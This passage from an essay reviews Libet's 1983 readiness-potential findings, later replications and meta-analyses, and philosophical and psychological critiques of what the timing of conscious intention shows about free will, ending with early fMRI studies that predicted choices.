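The famous figures of 550, 200 and 350 milliseconds come from the middle row. The last row, which gets less attention, comes from only five series, in which a small, irregular negative voltage often came before the main drift. When the researchers included this activity, by finding the point after which 90 per cent of the area under the curve lay, the gap in those series rose from 87 to 334 milliseconds. It hardly changed in the middle row, and fell to about 500 milliseconds in the series with planning. The size of the gap therefore depends quite heavily on what counts as the start, and the researchers judged the start of the main drift by eye, while a second person checked it.

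W stays between 183 and 233 milliseconds while the start of the drift moves by about three-quarters of a second. Libet's group explained this by saying the earliest drift reflects general preparation, which students could tell apart from the specific urge to move. That explanation is reasonable, but it means at least some of the readiness potential is not a decision to move now.

The average drift began before the average W in all 37 series. In 26 of the 36 series examined individually, no W report was earlier than the start of the average drift.

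The skin pulses provided a check on the clock. On average, students reported feeling the pulse 47 milliseconds before it arrived. If they also placed their urges about 50 milliseconds too early, the true W is nearer 150 milliseconds before movement, and the gap grows from 350 to 400. On average, then, the correction strengthened Libet's conclusion, but one man tended to report the pulse late, and in one of his sessions the correction cut the gap from 175 milliseconds to 40.

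Students also reported moving 86 milliseconds before their muscles became active. Libet's group suggested that the students were aware of the brain's command to move, not of the movement. Alternatively, reports made with this clock may not be very accurate, a possibility that later experiments examined in detail. An error of 100 milliseconds would still be too small to account for a gap of 350 milliseconds.

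Averaging is a bigger worry. Suppose the drift began 600 milliseconds before half of the movements and 200 milliseconds before the other half. The averaged drift would begin at 600 milliseconds, even though the drift and the urge began together in half of the cases. Libet's group replied that a few unusually early drifts could not explain the results, because they would have to occur in every series and would not produce such a steep rise. This reply does not address the possibility that a large share of the drifts in every series began early. The group saw no reason to assume such a mixture but could not rule it out.

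Libet's group also considered whether the students had been conscious of the urge earlier and forgotten its first phase, which Dennett and Kinsbourne later called an Orwellian revision. They said that nobody could test this directly and that no evidence supported it.

### Replications and the 2021 meta-analysis

The 1983 paper had more than 3,500 citations on Google Scholar by 2021, but its finding came from five people and needs repeating. *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) covered 43 studies, with 804 participants, in which people chose when to make a given movement. Only six of these studies, with 53 participants in total, had usable figures for the gap between the start of brain activity and W.

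Most of the studies timed a button press, which comes about 60 milliseconds after the muscle becomes active, so Braun and colleagues adjusted for the difference. The table's 1983 figures for brain activity are for unplanned movements.

| Interval | 1983 | Meta-analysis | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From brain activity to W | About 350 ms | 479 ms | 344–614 ms | 6 |
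| From brain activity to muscle activity | About 550 ms | 698 ms | 409–987 ms | 6 |
| From W to muscle activity | About 200 ms | 122 ms | 89–156 ms | 33 |
| Reported movement, relative to muscle activity | 86 ms before | 13 ms after | 1–24 ms after | 33 |

The rows don't add up because they draw on different sets of studies. The studies support the order Libet found, and the gap is, if anything, larger than the one he reported. But Braun and colleagues estimate that the true gap in another similar study could be anywhere from 116 to 842 milliseconds. When they allowed for small studies that may be unreported, their average fell to 422 milliseconds.

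Some studies measured the ordinary readiness potential. Others measured the *lateralised* readiness potential, the difference in activity between the two sides of the head that appears when the brain prepares to move one particular hand. In 2002 Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller found that people reported their intention to move before this lateralised activity began. If that is right, the earlier, ordinary readiness potential could reflect general preparation, before the brain has settled on a particular movement.

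Braun and colleagues found only one full replication of the 1983 experiment, published by Dominik and colleagues in 2018, and its results agreed with Libet's. But two studies without brain recordings found that people placed the urge well before the movement only if they had first practised reporting the time of the movement. People who began by reporting the urge gave similar times for both. The same effect may be present in Libet's own data, where the reported time of the urge was about 50 milliseconds earlier in sessions that began with reports of the movement.

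Given the evidence so far, I expect a larger replication to find the same order of events, but the number of milliseconds is not reliable enough to base much on.

### From the gap to a conclusion about decisions

The result matters because of an argument that many people have drawn from it:

1. The start of the readiness potential marks the decision to move.
2. W marks the moment at which the person becomes aware of that decision.
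3. The readiness potential starts before W.
4. So the person's awareness does not start the act.
5. The same holds for decisions in general.

Libet's group was more careful than this. They wrote that the brain decides to "initiate or, at the least, prepare to initiate" the movement before the person is aware of it, and the weaker claim, that the brain decides to prepare, doesn't establish premise 1. They thought their result might extend to other spontaneous acts, but explicitly left open the possibility that people consciously start acts they have deliberated about. Braun and colleagues cite the psychologists John Bargh and Daniel Wegner, who went further and built on the result to argue that free will does not exist.

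Each step has its critics. Some researchers dispute premise 1, arguing that the readiness potential is largely random activity that averaging makes look like a build-up. Libet's group had considered something similar, and replied that an unconscious process would still have to start the build-up. Doubts about the clock threaten premise 2, and a mixture of early and late drifts would weaken premise 3. Premise 5 assumes that a finger movement with nothing at stake is a fair sample of human choice. Experiments on choices that matter have since tested this assumption. *Conscious intention and human action*, a 2021 review, concludes that the problems with the readiness potential and the clock are so serious that Libet's results no longer count against the common-sense view that wanting to do something can cause people to do it.

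Several other objections accept the recordings and the reports, and question what follows from them.

### Wanting to move and deciding to move

The philosopher Alfred Mele distinguishes an urge from a decision with the example of someone who wants to meet friends for lunch at noon, also wants to go to a lecture at noon, and has to decide on one. He takes deciding to be the momentary act of forming an intention. An urge can come and go without the person forming any intention to act on it.

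Libet used "decision", "intention", "urge" and "wish" more or less interchangeably, and concluded that what people noticed at W had already been in the brain, unconsciously, for a third of a second. Mele proposes that the early activity is instead a possible cause of a later decision or urge. The decision might come at about W and be conscious from the start. If so, premise 1 is false, even if every measurement in the 1983 paper is correct.

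The students' descriptions fit this quite well. They said that urges appeared "out of nowhere" and that they sometimes did not act on them, which Libet took as evidence of a conscious veto. An urge that someone can ignore isn't yet a decision to move. If Libet's idea of neuronal adequacy also applies to urges, as his group suggested, the first part of the readiness potential could be the urge forming, without any decision.

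Mele supports his view with a reaction-time experiment by Patrick Haggard and Elena Magno. People watched a clock like Libet's and pressed a button as fast as they could when they heard a signal. Their muscles became active 231 milliseconds after the signal on average. In that time they had to hear the signal, form an intention to press and send the command to the hand. If an intention to move now can produce muscle activity in less than 231 milliseconds, it would be odd for the same kind of intention to take 550 milliseconds in Libet's students, so the result fits much better with an intention formed near W.

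One reply is that the people in the reaction-time experiment formed no new intention when they heard the signal, because they already intended to press whenever it came. Mele answers that Libet's students may equally have intended to flex whenever they felt an urge. The early brain activity would then lead to the urge, and the urge would act as the signal. Being told to let the urge appear on its own would encourage people to do the task this way.

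The other reply is that Libet's students were in no hurry, and a decision might take longer to reach the muscles in someone relaxed than in someone trying to be fast. So Mele's comparison makes an early decision less likely but can't exclude it.

Trevena and Miller provided better evidence in 2010. People saw a letter showing which hand to use, then heard a tone at a random time. In one condition they always pressed a key as quickly as possible after the tone. In the other they pressed on about half of the trials, and tried not to decide until they heard the tone. Average brain activity in the second before the tone did not differ by whether they went on to move. Trevena and Miller concluded that this activity did not represent a decision to move, and might come from paying attention to a task that calls for occasional movements. People took 322 milliseconds to press when they always had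 to and 355 when they had a choice, so choosing on the spot seems to have added very little time. However, they chose in response to a tone, so this is not quite the spontaneous decision that Libet studied.

Mele's suggestion that people notice the urge and then decide requires them to act quickly. W comes about 200 milliseconds before the muscle becomes active, or 150 with Libet's correction, and the average in the meta-analysis is 122. An urge doesn't have to travel through the ear as a tone does, but that is still little time to notice it, decide to act on it and move. The suggestion is much easier to believe if people become aware of the urge earlier than they report.

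### Can a decision with an unconscious cause start an act?

A conscious decision can have an unconscious cause and still help cause the movement. Some writers have inferred that, if the early activity causes the conscious decision, the decision is not among the causes of the movement. Mele compares the decision to the burning fuse of a firecracker, which is one of the causes of the explosion even though lighting the fuse caused it to burn.

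Whether this refutes step 4 depends on what it means to start an act. If only the first event in a causal chain can start an act, then a decision with earlier causes in the brain can't. On that definition, Libet's experiment was hardly necessary, since few neuroscientists would expect a decision to have no earlier causes.

Perhaps whatever settles that the movement will happen now is what starts it. In that case, if the early activity already made the movement almost certain, that would be evidence against the conscious decision starting it. The 1983 recordings can't show how likely the early activity made a movement, because they include only activity that was followed by one.

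Mele points to another of Libet's experiments, in which people prepared to flex at a set time but knew all along that they would not do it. Part of their brain activity still resembled a readiness potential. Since they intended not to flex at that time, they can't have been intending to do so. This kind of activity can therefore occur without an intention to move, though it might be a little different when people do intend to.

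### They had already decided to take part

By the time the spot began to circle, the students had agreed to take part, understood the task and chosen to begin the trial. They knew which hand they would move. Cheron and Cebolla (2026), in *The performance of mind*, argue that the conscious intention to move therefore came before the readiness potential. In their view, the exact timing of the movement is the only thing people learn late.

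Mele would call the students' earlier decision *distal*, because it concerns something to do later, and a decision to flex at once *proximal*. The distal decision was conscious, and nobody would have flexed without it. In that sense, awareness helped to start the act.

This is a good answer to anyone who claims that consciousness has no part in producing such movements, but a weaker one to Libet, who was asking about the decision to act *now*. Someone who decides on Monday to phone a friend on Tuesday hasn't yet settled the exact moment to pick up the phone. Ota (2020), in *Neuroscientific Threat to Free Will as Non-Veridicality of Agentive Experience*, adds that in surveys people see more freedom in immediate choices than in earlier plans. That explains why the result is unsettling, though people could be wrong about which is freer.

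The instructions strengthen the objection. The students had no reason to prefer one moment to another, and the experimenters had asked them not to think about when to move. A person who has consciously decided to leave the timing open loses little if unconscious activity settles it, but would lose a lot if unconscious activity settled whether to get married.

### Deciding before one knows it

The philosopher David Rosenthal thinks it should not worry us if the students really did decide at the start of the readiness potential. On his *higher-order* theory of consciousness, a mental state is conscious only when the person is aware of being in it, and that awareness is a further mental state. It is therefore natural for a decision to come a little before the awareness of it, just as a person can register a sound before becoming aware of hearing it.

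Rosenthal can therefore accept the first three premises, and even that awareness did not start the movement, but he denies that this makes the movement less free. Ota quotes him as writing that "there is no difference in respect of freedom between conscious and nonconscious volitions". The person still made the decision, and the decision still produced the movement. In *Consciousness and its function*, Rosenthal (2008) grants that it is plainly useful for people to be conscious and to be conscious of things, but finds it much less clear what they gain when their mental states are conscious too.

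Other philosophers use a similar distinction to challenge premise 2. As Ota explains, they argue that W marks when people became aware of their conscious will, which may be later than the conscious will itself. People can hear a refrigerator humming for some time before they notice that they hear it. If an urge can likewise be conscious before the person notices it, W is too late to mark when the urge became conscious. Rosenthal could not make this argument, because he thinks a state is conscious only if the person is aware of having it.

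Neither version predicts how long the lag should be. Both are as consistent with a gap of 50 milliseconds as with Libet's 350, so the size of his gap does not particularly support either. Rosenthal's defence also depends on the early activity being a decision. If Mele is right that it is only something that may lead to a decision, the students made no unconscious decision and Rosenthal's defence does not apply.

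Libet could agree with Rosenthal about the order of events and still find it disturbing, because he thought people mistakenly feel that they consciously start their voluntary acts. Ota develops this into a different argument. If unconscious activity starts our movements, he argues, then we don't will them freely *in the way we experience ourselves as doing*. This would hold even if a decision can have causes, or can be free without being conscious.

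This is probably the best reply to Rosenthal, but it relies on a claim about what deciding feels like. Ota cites philosophers who report that their choices seem to have no cause, but failing to notice a cause is different from experiencing the absence of one. It is also not obvious that Libet's students felt they had consciously started anything, since they described urges that came out of nowhere.

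## How people judge that and when they decided, since 1999

Libet accepted his students' reports that they had wanted to move, and treated their reports of when as roughly accurate. Many psychologists now think that the feeling of having decided is an inference made partly after the act. On this hypothesis, people judge that they meant to do something from clues such as a recent thought about it, the feel of the hand moving or a sound that follows. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes the hypothesis as one in which people's intentions are "partially reconstructed".

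Under this hypothesis, later clues might slightly alter a judgement that people base mainly on the decision itself, or they might determine the judgement almost entirely, in which case people have no direct knowledge of their decisions. W would be worthless as a sign of when someone decided only in the second case.

### Explaining an act one did not choose

The American neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied people whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. Usually only the left half can speak. Anything that appears to the left of where the person is looking goes to the right half, so an experimenter can give the right half a picture or an instruction that the speaking half never receives.

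In the 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of these patients, known as P.S., a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. P.S. then picked matching cards from a set, pointing to a chicken with the right hand, which the left half of the brain controls, and to a shovel with the left. The shovel went with the snow, but P.S. explained that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. In another test, the word "walk" appeared on the left, and the patient stood up and set off, explaining that it was to get a Coke.

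Gazzaniga called the system that produces these explanations the *interpreter*, and thought that everyone has one. The patients gave no sign that they were guessing, even though the surgery had cut off the speaking half of the brain from the real reason for the act. These patients show that people fill in a missing reason without noticing, but not how often the reason is missing when the brain is intact.

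In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tried to produce a false feeling of intention in students. A student and a second person, secretly working for the experimenters, rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved a pointer over a picture of many small objects, stopping about every half-minute. The student rated each stop from 0 (merely allowed it) to 100 (intended it). Meanwhile, the student heard words through headphones, and some of the words named objects in the picture.

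On some trials the second person forced the pointer to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. Students rated the stop at about 60 when they had heard "swan" one or five seconds earlier, and nearer 45 when they heard it 30 seconds before or one second after the stop. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people feel they have willed an act when a thought of the act comes shortly before it and matches it, and no other cause is obvious.

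In this experiment, the timing of a word changed how much the students thought they had intended the stop, but it did not make them firmly believe that they had. Their ratings were near the middle of the scale, and their own fingers were taking part in the movement. The experiment's reputation for making people claim movements that someone else forced on them therefore slightly overstates the result.

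### Choices that people misreport

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues used a conjuring trick to find out how well people keep track of their choices. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. The participants pointed to the face they found more attractive, and sometimes had to explain their choice while holding the photograph. On three trials, the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected.

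People noticed the swap at once only about 13 per cent of the time. The figure was no more than 26 per cent when the researchers included everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. Many people explained their choice by describing the face they hadn't picked. One mentioned liking earrings, though the woman they had picked wasn't wearing any.

Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*. It is strong evidence that people can make up reasons from whatever is in front of them. It is much weaker evidence about the feeling of deciding, because the participants had made a choice a few seconds earlier. They were wrong only about which face they had chosen, and therefore about why.

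Adam Bear and Paul Bloom studied choice more directly in *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice* (2016). People saw five white circles and silently picked one before one of them turned red. They then said whether they had picked the red circle, had picked another or had not had time to choose. The computer selected the red circle at random, so people who had already chosen should have picked it 20 per cent of the time. When the circle turned red very soon after the circles appeared, they claimed to have picked it about 30 per cent of the time. The excess faded at longer delays.

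An event after the supposed choice had therefore affected which circle people said they had chosen. Bear and Bloom regard this as postdiction, in which the red circle influences the choice but the person experiences the choice as having come first.

The size of the effect is easy to exaggerate. Suppose the red circle determines the answer on a fraction *f* of trials, and people choose independently on the rest. The share of "red" answers is then

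*f* + 0.2(1 − *f*)

which equals 0.3 when *f* is 0.125. So the red circle need only have determined the answer on one trial in eight, even at the short delays where the bias was strongest. Some of those answers may also have come from people who were only leaning towards a circle when it turned red, and counted that as a choice. Nobody has a sharp rule for when a leaning becomes a decision, particularly when they have a fraction of a second to make it and nothing depends on it.

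### The self as a story

David Oakley and Peter Halligan went much further in *Chasing the Rainbow* (2017), arguing that nonconscious brain systems produce everything we are conscious of as a continuous personal narrative, including the sense of being a self who decides. On their view, experiencing the narrative has no effect on it or on what the person does, just as a rainbow has no effect on the rain. They rely partly on hypnosis, in which a suggestion can make a person's arm rise while the person feels that they are not raising it.

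Most neuroscientists would accept that the brain produces conscious thoughts by processes people are not conscious of, but it doesn't follow that a thought makes no difference once it is conscious. Evidence for that would have to show that people act the same way whether or not they are conscious of deciding. The studies of split-brain patients, forced stops and swapped photographs don't make this comparison, since they all show people misjudging what they did or why.

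These cases are also a poor sample of human action. In each, an experimenter or a surgeon had removed or disguised the real cause, so people had to rely on other clues. Visual illusions occur for similar reasons, and we don't usually conclude from them that sight never informs us about the world. Hypnosis doesn't add much evidence either. If someone under hypnosis can raise an arm without feeling that they are doing it, the feeling isn't necessary for that movement, but it might still accompany a conscious intention that contributes to other movements.

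Some evidence suggests that conscious plans affect what people do. Mele cites experiments in which people who wanted to do something were much more likely to do it if they had also decided when and where. In one, all the women who had made such a plan to examine their breasts for lumps did so within a month, compared with about half of those who had not. Oakley and Halligan could reply that the nonconscious process that produced the plan also produced the action. But they could give the same reply whatever the experiments had found, so it can't count as support for their theory.

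### Changing the reported time after the act

The evidence is stronger that later events affect *when* people think they decided. In *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution*, Lau, Rogers and Passingham (2007) asked people to make simple spontaneous movements and report the time of either the intention or the movement. The researchers applied a magnetic pulse over the presupplementary motor area, a part of the frontal lobe involved in preparing movements, either immediately after the movement or 200 milliseconds later.

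The pulse made people report the intention as slightly earlier and the movement as slightly later. The shifts were about 10 milliseconds, and similar in size at both stimulation times. Pulses over another part of the brain did not have the same effect. Lau and colleagues concluded that the time at which an intention seems to begin depends partly on brain activity after the act.

If people timed their intention simply by subtracting a bit from the time of the movement, the two reports should have shifted in the same direction, but they shifted in opposite directions. Lau and colleagues suggest instead that the brain combines several uncertain clues, and that the pulse made some of them less reliable. As with magnetic pulses over visual cortex, the pulse could have affected people's memory of the experience and not the experience itself. But W is a report from memory, so it would be affected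 either way.

Banks and Isham (2009), in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, played a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds after people pressed a button, to suggest that they had pressed it later than they had. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided to press. With every delay except 5 milliseconds, the reported time of the decision was after the muscles had started the movement.

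Muscles become active about 60 milliseconds before a button press, so people could have reported deciding after their muscles started but before the press. This is possible even though nobody thinks they decide to press a button once their finger is already moving.

In a second experiment, people watched their hand on video. Delaying the picture by 120 milliseconds made them judge that they had decided 44 milliseconds later. Banks and Isham concluded that people mostly infer when they decided from the apparent time of the response, and that a brain event before the response could have only a small influence on the time they report.

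The results don't establish that last part. The delayed video moved the report by just over a third of the delay. Much of the rest presumably came from the feel of the finger, which the video left unchanged, but some could have come from the decision. To find out how much, an experimenter would have to change the time of the decision while keeping everything else the same. The tone's effect has also been modest in later work. In one repetition with 38 people, moving the tone from 5 to 60 milliseconds after the press shifted reports of decisions and presses by an average of 7 milliseconds.

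Much longer delays can have a bigger effect. In *Learning to infer the time of our actions and decisions from their consequences*, Matute, Cubillas and Garaizar (2017) had one group of students report when they pressed a key and another report when they decided to press it. A tone followed the press either immediately or after half a second, and a final set of trials had no tone.

| Tone | Reported time of press | Reported time of decision |
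|---|---|---|
| None | 8 ms before actual press | 24 ms before |
| Immediate | 11 ms before | 11 ms before |
| After 500 ms | 81 ms after | 28 ms after |

With the late tone, students on average placed the decision after the press. The error was largest in the first ten trials and had disappeared by the last ten, when they placed the decision at about the time of the press. Matute and colleagues think people learn from experience how much time to subtract from an event to work out when they caused it.

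Compared with the immediate tone, the late tone moved the reported time of the press by 92 milliseconds and the reported time of the decision by only 39. The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups were different people, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that people estimate when they acted and then subtract a fixed interval to get the time of the decision.

*The Feeling of Volition as a Retrospective Observational Inference* (Wu, 2019) describes a more dramatic illusion. People relaxed and flexed a thumb whenever they liked. As soon as the muscle became active, a machine clicked and sent a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex, making the thumb twitch. Many people said the click and the twitch came before they had decided to move. Some felt that the machine had read their mind and acted first, although it could not act until they had started moving.

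The click and the twitch are far more noticeable than the decision to flex a thumb, and people tend to date noticeable events early. So the illusion doesn't show that the decision was really late, but it does show that people can be wrong about the order of a decision and an event that must have followed the start of the movement.

### Acts and effects that seem closer together

The results of the tone experiments resemble *intentional binding*, an effect that Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported and named in 2002. A person presses a key and hears a tone a quarter of a second later. When they report the times on a clock like Libet's, they place the press later, and the tone earlier, than when each happens alone. *The readiness potential reflects intentional binding* explains that researchers measure the two shifts separately and treat them as parts of one effect, in which a voluntary act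 and its result seem closer together than they are.

*Intentional binding effect in children* gives typical figures from a first experiment with young adults. The press seemed 75.75 milliseconds later than it did alone, and the tone 75.5 milliseconds earlier. The apparent interval was therefore

250 − 75.75 − 75.5 = 98.75 milliseconds

When the movement was involuntary, the same calculation gave about 209 milliseconds, and when a tone replaced the movement, it gave about 263. Many researchers took this as a sign that binding measures the *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Such a measure would be convenient because people don't have to report whether they feel in control.

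Binding occurs reliably, but this interpretation of it is now in doubt. In an experiment that Han and colleagues describe, people pressed a key when they expected a flash. They pressed earlier when the wait had been started by their own keypress, or by a machine pressing a lever, than when it had been started by a visual signal. Knowing that one event causes another seems to be enough to make the interval between them feel shorter, whether or not anyone acted intentionally.

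Attention explains another part of the effect. Haggard and Jonathan Cole told people only after they had pressed a key whether to report the time of the press or the time of the tone. The reported times of the two events then nearly coincided, at a point between the actual times. People were much more accurate when they knew in advance which event to report. Han and colleagues also describe experiments in which moving people's attention around the clock face predictably changed the times they reported.

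The interval may not feel shorter. The 99 milliseconds come from subtracting one clock report from another, and nobody asked the participants how long the interval had seemed. When researchers do ask, they find a similar shortening on average. But one study that used both methods found moderate evidence that the people with strong binding on the clock were not the same people who underestimated the interval, so the two methods may measure different things.

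Whatever its cause, binding may make W too late, because people who report related events as closer together than they were may do the same with an urge and the movement it leads to. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex coincide with the subjective onset of movement intention* (2025) reports something like this in a paralysed man with an implant in his motor cortex. The implant controlled electrical stimulation of his muscles, so the researchers could separate his intention to move from the movement. The two seemed to him closer together in time than they were, and the effect was stronger than for a movement and its result. However, he was using an unusual device to move his own hand, which may have exaggerated the effect.

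### Practice, wording and the clock

W also varies when nobody is trying to mislead the participants. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which the average W ranges from 74 to 355 milliseconds before the movement. Whether researchers measure from the start of muscle activity or from the press of a button accounts for only about 60 milliseconds of that range.

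The wording of the instructions slightly affects people's reports. The interval between W and the reported movement is 28 milliseconds longer when the instructions mention an "urge" instead of an "intention". It also differs by 14 milliseconds depending on whether people report when their finger moved or when they pressed the button.

Practice seems to matter more. In their 2018 replication, Dominik and colleagues did not first train people to time skin pulses. According to Triggiani and colleagues, all three reported times were much later than Libet's. The table gives approximate times, measured from the pulse itself for the skin pulse and from the start of the movement for the rest. The last row applies Libet's skin-pulse correction to W.

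| Report | 1983 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Urge to move (W) | 200 ms before | 95 ms before |
| Movement | 86 ms before | 31 ms after |
| Skin pulse | 47 ms before | 146 ms after |
| W after correction | 153 ms before | 241 ms before |

The reported time of the urge was 105 milliseconds later in 2018 than in 1983 before correction, and 88 milliseconds earlier after it. The correction is evidently too unreliable to settle questions about differences this small. But the interval between the reported urge and the reported movement hardly changed, at 114 milliseconds in 1983 and 126 in 2018. People in the two experiments seem to have read the clock differently but agreed quite well about how long before the movement the urge came.

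Even that agreement may depend on practice. Dominik and colleagues had found earlier that people with no practice at timing the movement gave similar times for the urge and the movement. If this were always true, it would be a serious problem for Libet, because it would suggest that people separate the two only when the experiment teaches them to.

Bredikhin and colleagues (2023), in *(Non)-experiencing the intention to move*, tested this in Moscow with EEG as well as reports. They confirmed that people who had practised reporting the movement then placed the urge significantly earlier. But people without that practice also gave different times for the urge and the movement, so the difference isn't due only to training. The press release in Neuroscience News, *A Fresh Look at Free Will*, says that people without training can barely determine their intentions, which is nearly the opposite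 of the second finding.

The clock also introduces errors. Han and colleagues report that W, the reported time of the decision, moves closer to the keypress when the pointer is faster or the dial has few markings, but that pointer length and dial size make no difference. People also give later times for touches than for sounds or flashes, so Libet's correction, which was based on skin pulses, would have been different if he had used beeps. In one experiment, people placed 10 to 15 per cent of their decisions after the keypress, even without a deceptive tone.

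Averages across different groups of people are even less consistent. On average, people reported a simple sound 166 milliseconds too early in one study and 95 milliseconds too late in another. If people can misjudge a sound by that much, they are probably not much better at timing an urge. Unlike a sound, an urge may also have no clear beginning. People asked for a single position on the dial have to choose one, even if they felt nothing begin at that moment.

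### Cold hands

If people infer when they decided from how the movement felt, numbing the hand might change the time they report. In *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, Shum, Galang and Brass (2025) had 78 people hold a hand and forearm in water at 10°C for 20 seconds and then do Libet's task. The times are averages before the keypress.

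| Before the task | W |
|---|---|
| Right hand in cold water | 76 ms |
| Left hand in cold water | 67 ms |
| Right hand in warm water | 77 ms |

People always pressed with the right hand, so cooling the left hand controlled for pain and stress. The three averages are very close, and the statistical analysis strongly favoured no effect. The cold also did not change how long people waited before pressing.

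Shum and colleagues suspected that signals from the body contribute to the decision itself, and they designed the experiment to test whether a numb hand would delay it. The result is limited evidence about inference after the act. The cold was moderate, and people could still see the clock and presumably feel the key. Since they still had most of the usual clues, they would have had little reason to change their estimates. At most, the experiment shows that W does not shift with every change in what people feel.

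### Interrupting people before they act

Asking people about an intention before they act on it is a better way to test the inference account. Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, gave fast touch-typists a category, such as animals, and a minute to type as many examples as they could. Sometimes a tone interrupted them between words, and an on-screen question asked whether they had been about to type the next word. If they said yes, they had to type it.

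People didn't need to look at a clock or recall when an urge began. But because the tone prevented the movement, it was difficult to work out how long before the movement each tone had come. Huang and colleagues used each person's usual pace, which slowed as the minute went on, to estimate when they would have started typing. They then found the point at which people were equally likely to say yes or no.

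In the first experiment, with 23 people, this point came 1,081 milliseconds before the expected movement. In the second, with 28 people, it came 1,295 milliseconds before. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, from 395 to 1,766 milliseconds in the first experiment and from 771 to 1,819 in the second. When the researchers corrected for a bias in their method, both estimates rose to about 1.8 or 1.9 seconds. Even the lowest of these figures is well above Libet's 200 milliseconds.

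EEG recordings from 26 of the people in the second experiment also showed a stronger negative drift in the second before the tone when they went on to say yes. Huang and colleagues argue that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply make up their intentions after acting. The participants had no act to explain, and their answers went with a difference in brain activity that came before the tone.

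This is good evidence against the most extreme version of the inference account. It is consistent with a more moderate one, because people can make inferences before an act as well as after it. Someone who hears the tone with "giraffe" in mind might reasonably conclude that they were about to type it. On Wegner and Wheatley's theory, a thought that comes just before an act makes people feel that they intend it.

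Thinking of a word is also different from being about to type it, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the two. Libet's students made the same movement every time, so they had nothing to think of beforehand. The typists were aware of their intentions for a second or more, but for part of that time they may have known *what* they would type without having decided to start.

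Huang and colleagues favour an explanation that Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett proposed after an earlier probe experiment. On this account, people can at first notice an intention only if someone asks, and later notice it unprompted. W would record the later stage, which would explain why clocks and probes give such different answers. But the question may also create some of the awareness that people report, as Dennett and Kinsbourne would expect.

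### How far W supports the argument

The second premise of the argument from Libet's 1983 result is that W, the reported time of the urge to move, marks when a person becomes aware of the decision to move. W doesn't have to be very accurate for this premise, as long as its error is smaller than the gap of roughly 350 to 480 milliseconds between the start of the brain activity and the reported urge.

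None of the tones, videos or magnetic pulses moved W by more than about 50 milliseconds. Differences between laboratories are larger, but even the earliest average, 355 milliseconds before the movement, is later than the usual start of the readiness potential. The measured biases are therefore too small to reverse the average order of events, but they could matter in individual cases. *Lost in time* (2015) describes a replication in which one participant's intention came before the readiness potential, according to one method of finding the potential's start.

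People always report W, the time they became aware of intending to move, after they have moved. The movement could therefore shift every report towards the time of the movement, and comparing one set of clock reports with another would never reveal it. The probe experiments avoid this problem, and they place awareness more than a second before the act. If that figure applied to Libet's task, people would often be aware of an intention before the readiness potential began. But nobody knows how much of that interval is due to the typing task or to being asked.

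There is also some doubt about which event people are timing. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* suggests that people asked for the moment of the decision or the urge report when they finally settled on moving, not when they began to consider it, though they may have been conscious of that earlier stage too. The reported times match an increase in fast brain rhythms in areas that help form the final intention, so on this reading W is a reasonable measure of when a decision ends but a poor one of when awareness began.

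If W reflected awareness of whatever the readiness potential represents, the two should vary together. Bredikhin and colleagues found that they didn't. In 1999 Haggard and Martin Eimer had found that W varied with the lateralised readiness potential, but Alexander Schlegel and colleagues later failed to confirm this. Noisy clock reports could hide a real connection, but so far there is little evidence that people who report W are reporting when they became conscious of the process that the EEG picked up earlier.

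W probably shows, to within a couple of hundred milliseconds, when people would say they had decided to move. That is accurate enough to support the claim that some brain activity comes before the reported decision, but not the second premise, which also requires that people were unaware of any intention until then.

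## Predicting actions from brain activity, since 2008

The doubts about W would matter much less if brain activity showed a choice several seconds before people reported making it, because nobody thinks their reports are wrong by that much. Since 2008, researchers have tried to predict which movement a person will make and when.

In Libet's experiment, students chose when to move but not which hand to use, so the readiness potential might have prompted them to decide without affecting what they decided. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism*, a philosophical article, makes a similar objection to arguments against free will that rely on Libet. A group led by John-Dylan Haynes in Germany avoided the objection by giving people two buttons and trying to predict which they would press.

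### Left or right, seconds ahead

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reported an experiment using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. People lay in a scanner watching a letter that changed twice a second. Whenever they felt the urge, they chose the left or the right button and pressed it immediately. They then identified the letter that was on the screen when they decided. On average they pressed 21.6 seconds into the trial, and they reported making nearly 90 per cent of their decisions in the last second before the press.

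The researchers trained a computer program to tell left presses from right by the pattern of activity in a small patch of brain, then tested it on presses not used in training. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, behind the forehead, predicted the choice better than chance 7 seconds before the reported decision. Blood flow takes a few seconds to respond to neurons, so the neural activity may have occurred up to 10 seconds before the reported decision. A region around the precuneus, towards the back of the brain, also carried information about the choice in advance. Neither region became more active overall, and only the fine pattern of activity differed between left and right.

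The predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time, according to Lages and Jaworska (2012) in *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?* Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner and analysed data from eleven people. They could predict the choice from about 7.5 seconds ahead, but their accuracy peaked at 57 per cent, just before the reported decision.

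In a press release that Medical Xpress (2008) reprinted, Haynes's group said they did not know where the brain makes the final decision or whether a person could still reverse a choice that these regions had prepared.

### A decision or a leaning

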